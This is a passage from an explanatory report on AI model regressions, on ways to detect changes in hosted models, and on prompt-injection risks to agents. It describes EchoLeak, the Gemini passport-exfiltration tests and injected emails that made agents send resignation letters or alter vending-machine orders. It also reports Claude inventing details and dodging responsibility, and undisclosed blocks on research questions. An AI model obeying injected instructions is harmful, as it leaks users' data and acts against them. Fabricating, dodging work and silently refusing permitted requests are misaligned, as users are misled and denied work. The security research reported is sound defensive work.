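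Anthropic's privacy controls slowed the 2025 investigation because they limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Engineers could see that complaints were rising but could not read many of the exchanges behind them. Weakening the controls would speed up debugging but seriously reduce users' privacy. Voluntary reports avoid this problem, and Anthropic credits them in both postmortems with helping it isolate the faults.

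Overlapping faults made every other difficulty worse. In late August 2025, a Sonnet 4 user could be affected by the routing fault, the corrupted output or possibly the compiler fault. Between 26 March and 7 April 2026, someone who resumed an old session at the default effort got less reasoning and then lost that reasoning too. When several faults are active, fixing one may leave so many complaints that the fix appears to have failed. Engineers may then undo a good fix or abandon a correct explanation.

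### How long each fault lasted

| Fault | Models | Live until fixed | Days | Published effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August to 4 September 2025 | 30 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | 8 | No rate given |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 26 August to 4 September (Haiku 3.5) or 12 September (Opus 3) 2025 | 9 or 17 | No rate given |
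| Lower default effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | 34 | "Slightly lower intelligence" in internal tests |
| Deleted reasoning | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | 15 | No rate given |
| Brevity instruction | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 16 to 20 April 2026 | 4 | 3% drop on one evaluation |

The routing fix took longer to reach everyone than the table suggests. Anthropic finished deploying it on its own platform and Google's on 16 September, and expected to finish on Amazon's by 18 September.

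The number of days measures different things in different rows. Anthropic had chosen the lower effort setting deliberately, so the 34 days are mostly the time it took to change its mind. Engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause of the caching bug. The brevity instruction lasted only four days, probably because engineers were already examining Claude Code's instructions line by line in response to earlier complaints. Anthropic had added it while that investigation was under way.

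Anthropic opened an investigation in late August 2025, about three weeks after the first complaints. In 2026, it began looking into reports in early March, almost as soon as the first change went live. Yet its public explanation came 50 days after the first fault, compared with 43 days in 2025. Speaking to LeadDev, Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, remarked on the delay but called the postmortem a constructive step.

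Anthropic's early replies made the wait worse for its customers. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Executives later said they had made changes to reduce delays and in response to feedback, and had announced them in the public changelog. Some users felt "gaslit", and many suspected that Anthropic was rationing scarce computing power. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but it attributed the faults in Claude Code to specific technical causes.

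### The logs of one heavy user

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who posted it on GitHub in April 2026. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* linked her to the account that posted it. She wrote that Claude could not be trusted with complex engineering, and TechRadar quotes her as saying every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences.

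Her evidence was an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions between 30 January and 1 April. The sessions belonged to a programmer who published the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis from 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. The main figures come from counting what Claude did in the sessions.

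| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per file edited | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These measurements are useful because they record behaviour and do not depend on anyone's impression of quality. Claude, like a human programmer, will often break something if it edits a file without reading it. The interruptions reached 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between 24 March and 1 April.

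Anthropic's postmortem supports part of this. Users were right that Claude Code had become worse and that reduced reasoning was involved. The lower default effort took effect four days before the period benvanik labels degraded. The caching bug went live on 26 March, near the start of the worst stretch, and caused the kind of forgetfulness he describes. The brevity instruction came too late to affect his figures.

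But most of the decline in the logs came before any change that Anthropic named. Reads per edit had fallen from 5.2 in the week of 9 February to 2.8 the following week. The analysis also estimates the length of each block of Claude's reasoning from the length of the signature attached to it, because the two are closely correlated (0.97). By this estimate, the median fell from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February and about 600 by mid-March, with more than nine-tenths of the fall coming before 4 March.

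The analysis attributes the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, which reached all the sessions between 5 and 12 March. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied that this affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how long to reason and became the default on 9 February with the launch of Opus 4.6. Adaptive thinking fits the February decline much better than hidden reasoning does. But if benvanik moved to Opus 4.6 at the same time, the model had changed too, and his published figures do not separate the models. He objected in the same discussion that he had set effort to the maximum and switched adaptive thinking off, though he did not say when.

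A later exchange gives more reason to suspect adaptive thinking. Cherny read five transcripts that another user had submitted and confirmed that every request had used high effort. Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it invented details, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny said that his team was investigating and suggested turning adaptive thinking off for the time being. The user did so and reported similarly poor results, while someone else said it made a huge difference. Five transcripts from one person are thin evidence, but Anthropic left the matter out of its postmortem. Willison (2026) took the postmortem to mean that the models themselves were not to blame. That fairly summarizes the three faults Anthropic described, but it leaves open whether adaptive thinking contributed to the other problems by letting the model skip reasoning.

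The log analysis also has weaknesses. In early March, benvanik went from running one to three sessions at a time to running between five and ten or more, across ten projects. Claude's requests rose 80-fold between February and March, from 1,498 to 119,341, although he typed about the same number of prompts. The first column of the table covers only about 1,200 edits, against about 15,000 in the last. He was running more agents on different work with less supervision, which could account for some of the errors and interruptions. The analysis acknowledges the expansion but still attributes a large part of the extra requests to worse quality, without a way to separate the effects of the two.

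A script that caught Claude giving up early or dodging responsibility went off 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March, and never before then. This figure is widely repeated but should be treated with caution. According to the analysis, benvanik added each of the script's phrases in response to an incident and had not needed the script earlier. If he was not running it in February, the earlier zero doesn't show that Claude behaved any better then.

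The claim that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy is even weaker. After 8 March, estimated reasoning was 18% shorter in the evenings and at night than during US Pacific working hours, the opposite of what users suspected. The analysis still presents the hourly variation as a sign of rationing, but the estimate for its most striking hour is based on 13 blocks of reasoning.

Other outside measurements leave the size of the decline uncertain. Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, counting defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan also cites tests by Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. These tests show almost no change between models, but they do not compare the same product before and after March. InfoQ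 (2026) reports that Reddit users also pointed out that Claude Code hands some work to the cheaper Haiku model, which the postmortem does not address.

### The remedies of 2025 and 2026

After the first episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working versions from broken ones, continuous quality checks on the live systems, and tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing their privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

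Seven months later, Anthropic's evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting, though this does not prove that the company broke its promises. Anthropic says that in 2026 it could immediately confirm that the API and the servers running the models were unaffected, which it had been unable to do in August 2025. The new checks may well have helped. But the 2026 faults were in Claude Code, which runs on top of the API. A request sent directly to the model does not include Claude Code's instructions, its default effort setting or its method of trimming old reasoning, so even perfect tests of the API would not have detected the faults.

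The second set of remedies targets that outer layer. Anthropic said it would have more of its staff use the exact public version, test every change to Claude Code's instructions on each model with a broad set of evaluations, and keep checking the effect of individual lines. Any change that might reduce intelligence would get a trial period and a gradual rollout. These measures would probably have caught the brevity instruction, since a broader set of evaluations eventually caught it.

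They would have been less likely to catch the caching bug. Staff using the public version could still have missed it, because the display change suppressed it in most command-line sessions there too. The trial period applies only if somebody recognises that a change might reduce intelligence, and engineers saw this one as a way to save money. xAI's rules on testing updates have the same weakness. Automated review might help. When Anthropic reran its review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. However, this was one bug that the engineers already knew about, and Anthropic did not say how many false alarms the tool raises.

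Some users wanted Anthropic at least to announce changes to Claude's instructions. InfoQ quotes one who found it deceptive to change them after publishing benchmark results obtained with the old ones. Anthropic said it would explain its product decisions more fully on X and GitHub. Less than two months later, in June 2026, it launched its Fable 5 model with undisclosed limits on some questions about language-model research, according to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026). It withdrew the limits on 10 June and admitted that it should have told users about them. It denied training Claude to sabotage their work and said it would notify users in future when it blocked or redirected a request.

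## How to tell that a hosted model has changed

Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to find some of the faults that had made Claude worse, even though they could inspect their own servers. Their customers could only send requests and read the answers. Most people who build on a language model are in the same position as those customers, because the model is hosted, which means that it runs on the provider's computers and the provider can change it without telling them. Cheap tests can now detect many such changes, but finding out whether the answers have got worse takes much more work.

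### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. They sent the same questions to both versions of each model through OpenAI's API, with the default instructions and a temperature of 0.1, which makes answers vary only a little from run to run. A typical question was whether 17077 is prime. For this question, they told the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]".

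The revised paper covers eight tasks, which are those in the table plus an opinion survey, questions that required several Wikipedia searches, a US medical licensing exam and visual puzzles. A "happy number" is one that eventually reaches 1 if you keep replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits.

| Task (number of questions) | Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
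|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000) | Correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counting happy numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Programming (50) | Passed as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Programming (50) | Passed after removal of non-code text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

Many users already believed that GPT-4 had got worse, and they took the first version of the paper as proof. But Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very hard to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

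Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the earlier paper had measured a change in behaviour, which is what a model does with a particular prompt. A loss of capability would mean that no prompt could restore the old performance. They also found that the first version of the paper had tested the models on 500 numbers that were all prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that all four models were guessing and were equally bad at the task.

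Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers. The results support the objection for the June version of GPT-4, which called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It got only about 2.4% of the primes right, which looks like a collapse in performance on a test made up only of primes. On the balanced test, it did about as well as random guessing.

The March version's 84% is harder to reconcile with the claim that every model was guessing. This is probably because the two teams chose different composites. Chen and colleagues picked theirs at random between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 95% of the composites in that range have a factor below 30. Narayanan and Kapoor left out all composites with factors that small to prevent shortcuts, such as checking the last digit. A model that answers "prime" unless it finds a small factor would do well on Chen and colleagues' revised test but fail Narayanan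 and Kapoor's.

Most of the fall in GPT-4's score came from how it handled the instruction to think step by step. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Adding it raised the March score to 84.0% but barely changed the June score. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its answers averaged four characters, compared with 638 for the March version. This looks like changed behaviour. A prompt that restored the March score would have confirmed it, but neither publication reports one.

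The programming result depends even more on the scoring. In June, GPT-4 wrapped its code in marks that format it for a chat window, and the automatic judge rejected the marks as invalid code. After Chen and colleagues removed them, the pass rate was 52% for March and 70% for June. With 50 problems, that is nine more passes, which would fall just short of statistical significance if the two sets of results were independent. The marks broke software that ran the output directly, although people reading it in a chat window got slightly better code. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability.

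OpenAI had labelled the March and June versions as different, so nobody was misled about which one they were using. But providers often update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an example from Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

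### Is the same model still answering?

A customer can't simply send the same prompt twice and compare the answers, because an unchanged model will often word them differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two whole sets of answers to the same prompts. One set comes from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model or the same API a month earlier. The other comes from the API under test. They then calculate

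D = (average similarity within the reference set) + (average similarity within the API set) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

Similarity is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token or character. If one model wrote both sets, answers are about as similar between the sets as within them, and D is close to zero. If answers match at an average of 20 positions out of 50 within each set but only 17 between them, D is 20 + 20 − 2 × 17 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, an auditor can pool the answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and count how often the groups give a D of at least 6.

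With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical change about three times in four. The changes included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save money. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one company. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies tested, and its endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say the company did not see the results before publication.

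Gao and colleagues also trained a Llama model further on computer code and could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. This is an example of the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle, and it means that an auditor doesn't have to guess which subject a change will affect.

Comparing token probabilities is far cheaper. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest token probabilities along with the answer. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with these log probabilities. The values vary even when nobody has changed the model, because other users' requests in the same batch affect the calculation and requests may go to different chips. The method therefore averages each token's log probability over many requests and compares the averages from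 two periods.

In laboratory tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. At GPT-4.1's prices, one request an hour would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for hourly sampling with Gao and colleagues' test and $332 with a benchmark of 100 algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 live endpoints hourly for up to several months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the 37 is confirmed. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius, said it made changes regularly. At least one of the 37 looked superficial, since the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The method also works only where a provider reports token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to hosted models, 23%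 of the reachable endpoints did.

A later method called B3IT needs only the text of the answer. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, exploit near-ties. For some prompts, the two likeliest tokens are so close that tiny fluctuations decide between them, even at temperature zero. Even a slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens stops appearing. The method works as follows:

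1. Send many random one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five that produced more than one answer.
2. Send each of the five 50 times and record how often each answer appears.
3. At every later check, send each prompt three times and compare the answers with the record.

If two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a one in four chance of giving the same answer three times in a row. It would do so on all five prompts only about once in 1,000 checks.

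Over 23 days, B3IT found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.52 per endpoint a year. However, in a separate search of 131 fairly cheap endpoints, 22% had no usable prompts. Two of the 131 hid the model's reasoning, so the first token it produced was invisible. Many of the most capable models now reason before they answer, which could limit the method's use on the models customers most want to monitor.

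Some customers buy access through a relay, a middleman that passes requests on to the model's provider and could save money by secretly using a cheaper model. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, identify models by their habits. When told to pick at random from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, models have favourites, and the favourites differ between models. An audit sends five such prompts 50 times each and compares the choices with a stored record from the official source. Each prompt yields a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the model is the same. The five are then combined:

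T = average of tan[π(½ − p)], and the overall p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π

If one prompt gives p = 0.001 and the other four each give p = 0.5, T is about 64 and the overall p-value is about 0.005. A plain average of the five p-values would be 0.4, which would hide the low p-value from the first prompt.

Miao and colleagues tried this on 16 current models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for every other. For the four models whose costs they analysed, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct, and an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048. They knew which model was answering, so the results do not show how many commercial relays cheat. A dishonest relay could recognise the audit prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses queries designed to be hard to recognise,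 but the auditor must run an authentic copy of the model, which is impossible with closed models such as Claude.

All of these methods can detect a difference, but they don't identify its cause or show whether it is good or bad. A new safety instruction, a cheaper chip and a stolen set of weights could all produce the same test result. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone could make an unchanged model fail. In Gao and colleagues' data, the distance between two endpoints explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their programming scores differed.

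Finding no change with these tests is also weak evidence that a system is safe. A test of the first token may miss a change that makes answers shorter, and a direct test of the API would have missed the 2026 faults in Claude Code. Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their cheap checks to trigger a fuller investigation.

### How many tasks it takes to see a small fall

Suppose an alarm has gone off and a developer wants to know whether the model has got worse at her company's work. The old version solved 80% of tasks, and she wants to detect a fall to 77%. The number of tasks she needs for each version is roughly

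n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²

where d is the size of the fall, 0.03. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of comparisons in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. V measures how much luck each task adds to the comparison. If the two versions get different tasks, V is 0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.337, and n is about 2,940. The whole comparison takes 5,880 runs. Because d is squared, a fall half as large would take about four times as many.

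Much of that luck comes from the tasks themselves. One version may happen to get more of the hard ones, and only a large sample evens this out. If both versions attempt the same tasks, neither can get an easier set. Suppose the results come out like this:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version passes** | 75% | 5% |
| **Old version fails** | 2% | 18% |

The scores are still 80% and 77%, but 93% of tasks have the same result under both versions and cancel out when she subtracts one score from the other. Only the 7% that changed add random variation to the difference, so V falls to about 0.07 and n to about 610. In a sample of that size, she would expect about 31 tasks to get worse and 12 to get better. She then calculates how often 43 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly. Such splits are rare enough to rule out chance.

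The reduction in tasks depends on the two versions mostly succeeding and failing on the same tasks. If their results were unrelated, about 18% of tasks would get worse and 15% would get better, V would return to about 0.337, and pairing would not reduce the number of tasks needed. Random variation between runs makes the results less related. If it caused another 3% of tasks to get worse and another 3% to get better, for totals of 8% and 5%, the developer would need about 1,130 tasks. She could reduce this number by running each task several times and averaging the results.

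The medical exam in Chen and colleagues' study is a real example of paired results. GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% in March to 82.4% in June, but 12.2% of its answers changed. At most 8.2% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.0% from wrong to right. Both figures would be lower if some answers changed from one wrong answer to another. GPT-3.5's score fell by only 0.8 points, although 27.9% of its answers changed. A hospital that had checked particular GPT-3.5 answers in March could not have relied on getting the same ones in June, even though the overall score had barely moved.

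An outside developer may not be able to run the old version. In 2023, for example, OpenAI kept old versions available for only a few months. She can still make a paired comparison if she saved the old version's answers to a fixed set of tasks before the change. The 610 tasks must also be independent of one another, because ten rewordings of one problem provide much less information than ten different problems.

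### Where false alarms come from

Random variation is the simplest reason a score can change when the model hasn't. Suppose a developer tests an unchanged model that solves 80% of tasks, and draws 610 new tasks each month. About one month in ten, the score will be at least three points lower than the month before. The developer can measure this noise by testing the same version twice. When Chen and colleagues repeated their opinion survey on GPT-3.5, the March version gave different answers on 2.8% of questions and the June version on 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of opinions differed, which is well above this noise and so clearly a real change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that the earlier drift studies it reviews do not report the smallest change they could have detected.

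A changed grader can also make an unchanged model appear to improve or decline. The grader is often another hosted language model, and its provider can update it too. If the new grader is slightly stricter, every system it marks will seem to get worse on the same day. Developers should therefore keep the full text of old answers as well as the scores, so that the new grader can mark both the old answers and the new ones.

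Prompt format causes similar trouble, because automatic checks tend to be stricter than people. For one test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to put a yes-or-no answer in square brackets. Its success rate fell from 99.5% in March to 0.5% in June, mostly because it had begun to capitalise the first letter. Format can also produce a false improvement. GPT-4's score on the Wikipedia task rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the software around the model had rejected correct answers in March that were not in the layout it expected. In an October talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) named sensitivity to prompts as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models. Testing each version with several wordings of the same task shows whether a fall in the score depends on one particular wording.

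The last source of false alarms is the number of comparisons. A developer who tracks 20 independent measures, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each time she tests an unchanged model. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of measures. Gao and colleagues used it when they combined three sets of prompts. With 20 measures, the threshold becomes 0.25%, and the paired test needs about 1,160 tasks instead of 610 to detect a three-point fall.

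More frequent checks produce more false alarms. The token-probability study monitored 189 endpoints hourly for a combined total of almost 43 years, which required about 375,000 comparisons. A 5% threshold would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change only when the difference exceeded its recent average by at least 12 standard deviations and was also large in absolute terms. B3IT instead required the new pattern to last at least four days. The first rule will miss small changes, and the second will miss a fault that somebody fixes within a day or two.

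A developer who sees one of her 20 measures fall can also repeat that test on fresh tasks before she acts. If the fall was a fluke, the second test has only about a 2.5% chance of showing another significant fall.

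## When attackers adapt: continuous prompt-injection testing

Fresh tasks can settle a doubtful test result because, unlike attackers, they do not adapt to the system. When attackers adapt, last month's results may not apply to this month's attacks. This problem is most serious for AI agents, which act through tools such as a mailbox or a web browser.

### What mail, web pages and tools add

A chatbot without tools reads only what its developer and its users write. An agent also reads emails, web pages and files from other people, and it may be able to send messages, spend money or delete files. Tay and Grok also read hostile posts, but neither could open a user's mailbox. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in content that an agent will read, and the agent carries them out instead of doing what its user asked.

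*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to eliminate. In one example, a job applicant can try to trick a recruiter's CV-scoring tool by hiding an instruction in the CV. Databases had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text that someone types into a web form runs as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they receive everything as one sequence of tokens and predict the next one. Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in a CV, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them.

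Each new content source or tool also adds combinations to test. An agent that reads four kinds of content and acts through five tools has 20 source-tool pairs, any of which an attacker might exploit. Adding a fifth source creates five more pairs, even if the model stays the same. Testing the model only as a plain chatbot covers none of these pairs.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, the security start-up Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, which it named EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, calls it the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim did not have to click on anything. The attacker only had to send an email. Copilot could read it in the background, follow its hidden instructions, collect sensitive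 information from the company's files and conceal where the instructions had come from.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) breaks the attack on Microsoft's Copilot into four parts: an email from an outsider, Copilot's access to the organisation's documents, a model that follows instructions in the text it retrieves, and a way for data to leave. Most of these are ordinary features of an office assistant. Microsoft could have tested the mail connection and the document search separately and found nothing wrong with either.

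Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The repair took about five months, according to Goldman. Microsoft first tried a fix in April but found further problems in May, and Aim waited until June to publish. Adir Gruss, one of Aim's founders, said five months was very long for such a repair. He thought this was partly because the flaw was new, so Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain the problem to them. The problems found after the April fix suggest that a repair needs to be tested against new attacks as well as the original one.

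Microsoft says it fixed the flaw before anyone exploited it. Such assurances depend on what the logs record. *Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and the employer's security software might have had no record of the request. Researchers reported that flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, again with no sign of a campaign against real users.

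Copilot continued to have security flaws. *CVE-2026-42824* records one that allowed an unauthorised attacker to obtain information over a network, and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* records another. Microsoft had fixed both by the time it published the records. It classified them as unsafe handling of input, a category broader than prompt injection, so they may not be repeats of EchoLeak.

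### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

Email filters faced adaptive attackers long before AI agents did. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that spammers change their messages in response to the filter, so a filter trained on old spam soon faces a different kind. They treated filtering as a game in which each change to a message carries a penalty for the spammer, and designed a filter to counter a spammer who makes the best changes available.

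Google DeepMind has measured how much this matters for agents. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, gave Gemini made-up conversations that contained private data, such as a passport number. Gemini then read an email or calendar entry that the attacker controlled. The attack succeeded if Gemini sent the data to the attacker, who could not see the conversation and so needed one injection that worked on many people. The ideal injection is

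x* = the x that maximises E[A(x, u, d)]

where u is the user's request, d is the private data, and A is 1 if the data reaches the attacker and 0 if it does not. E is the average over the requests and data that the attacker might encounter. Automated attackers approximated x* by trying injections on one set of conversations, and Shi and colleagues scored the best ones on a separate set.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on earlier versions. When Shi and colleagues replayed 1,799 prompts containing injections built to beat Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They then had three automated attackers search for new injections against Gemini 2.5. The table gives the share of unseen conversations in which each attacker's best injection obtained a passport number.

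| Type of search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search, ordinary language | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Writer and critic, ordinary language | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random strings | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Attack success rates fell by about 47 percentage points on average. But an attacker can choose whichever method works best, and the best method against the calendar tool still succeeded 94.6% of the time. Google had included the email tool in Gemini 2.5's training but not the calendar tool, so some of the protection may not extend to tools missing from the training. The tests also left out the additional safeguards in the public version of Gemini.

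Fixed attacks sometimes work better than adaptive ones. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against the three attackers. In eight of the 24 combinations, injections built against the undefended model worked better than new ones built against the defence. The researchers suspect that some defences give the search poor feedback while leaving the model vulnerable. A failed search can therefore be falsely reassuring, so testers should also keep the old attacks in their regression suite.

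Defences work better in combination. A warning that told the model not to reveal private information held the branching search to a 10.8% success rate on Gemini 2.0's calendar. With Gemini 2.5, the same warning cut the rate from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning would be awkward in a real product because people sometimes want an assistant to share their details. Even at 6.2%, an attacker who reached 1,000 people in this situation would obtain about 62 passport numbers.

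More generally, as *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found, adaptive attacks have broken published defences that looked strong on fixed tests.

### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

OpenAI has built adaptive attacks into the maintenance of ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser whose agent can view pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a cycle with four steps:

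1. A language model trained as an attacker proposes an injection.
2. A simulator works out how the browser agent would respond and returns a full record of its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection and tries it in the simulator again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that succeed. It also uses the records to improve monitoring, the agent's standing instructions and other safeguards.

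In one example, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead.

OpenAI trains the attacker by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. This suits the search because a successful attack is easier to recognise than to write. A program can check whether the agent sent the resignation letter, so nobody has to write an example attack for the attacker to learn from. The method also works for goals that take the agent tens or even hundreds of steps, where success or failure becomes clear only at the end. OpenAI's other reasons are that the attacker improves as the underlying language models improve, and that its cycle of trial and revision resembles the way human attackers work.

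Training an attacker is still difficult when it rarely succeeds. If an untrained attacker succeeds once in 200 attempts, there is only a 27% chance that any of 64 attempts at a goal will succeed. If none does, the attacker has no success to learn from. The simulator helps because it lets the attacker see how far the agent went before stopping. An outsider would have less information because OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning.

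By December 2025, OpenAI had used this cycle to find a new class of attacks and had given all Atlas users a retrained agent. The company says some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. But it published no success rates for the old and new agents, so outsiders cannot tell from the post how much safer the update made Atlas. It also did not say how many days its "rapid response loop" took to get from discovery to repair.

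### GPT-Red

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) describes a stronger attacker, also called GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained alongside a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. The requirement to complete the task matters because an agent that ignored every email would be safe from injections but useless. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate injections for training GPT-5.6, and it keeps GPT-Red private.

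To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI built an internal copy of a public red-teaming contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The scenarios differed from those GPT-Red had trained on, so its skill extended beyond its training scenarios. But OpenAI does not say how many attempts each side had. If the human figure comes from the original contest, it probably understates what people can do, because GPT-5.1 was added to that contest late and received fewer attempts than any other model.

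GPT-Red also attacked a real system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, built by Andon Labs. It practised on a simulated copy, which kept its failed attempts away from customers, and then attacked the live machine. It achieved all three of its goals, getting the machine to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. One vending machine is a small sample, but the test is good evidence that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live agent.

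According to OpenAI, its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. That figure does not measure the risk from a malicious email, which would be an indirect injection like EchoLeak, where the attack arrives in content from somebody else. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that OpenAI's percentages measure attempts in its own test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

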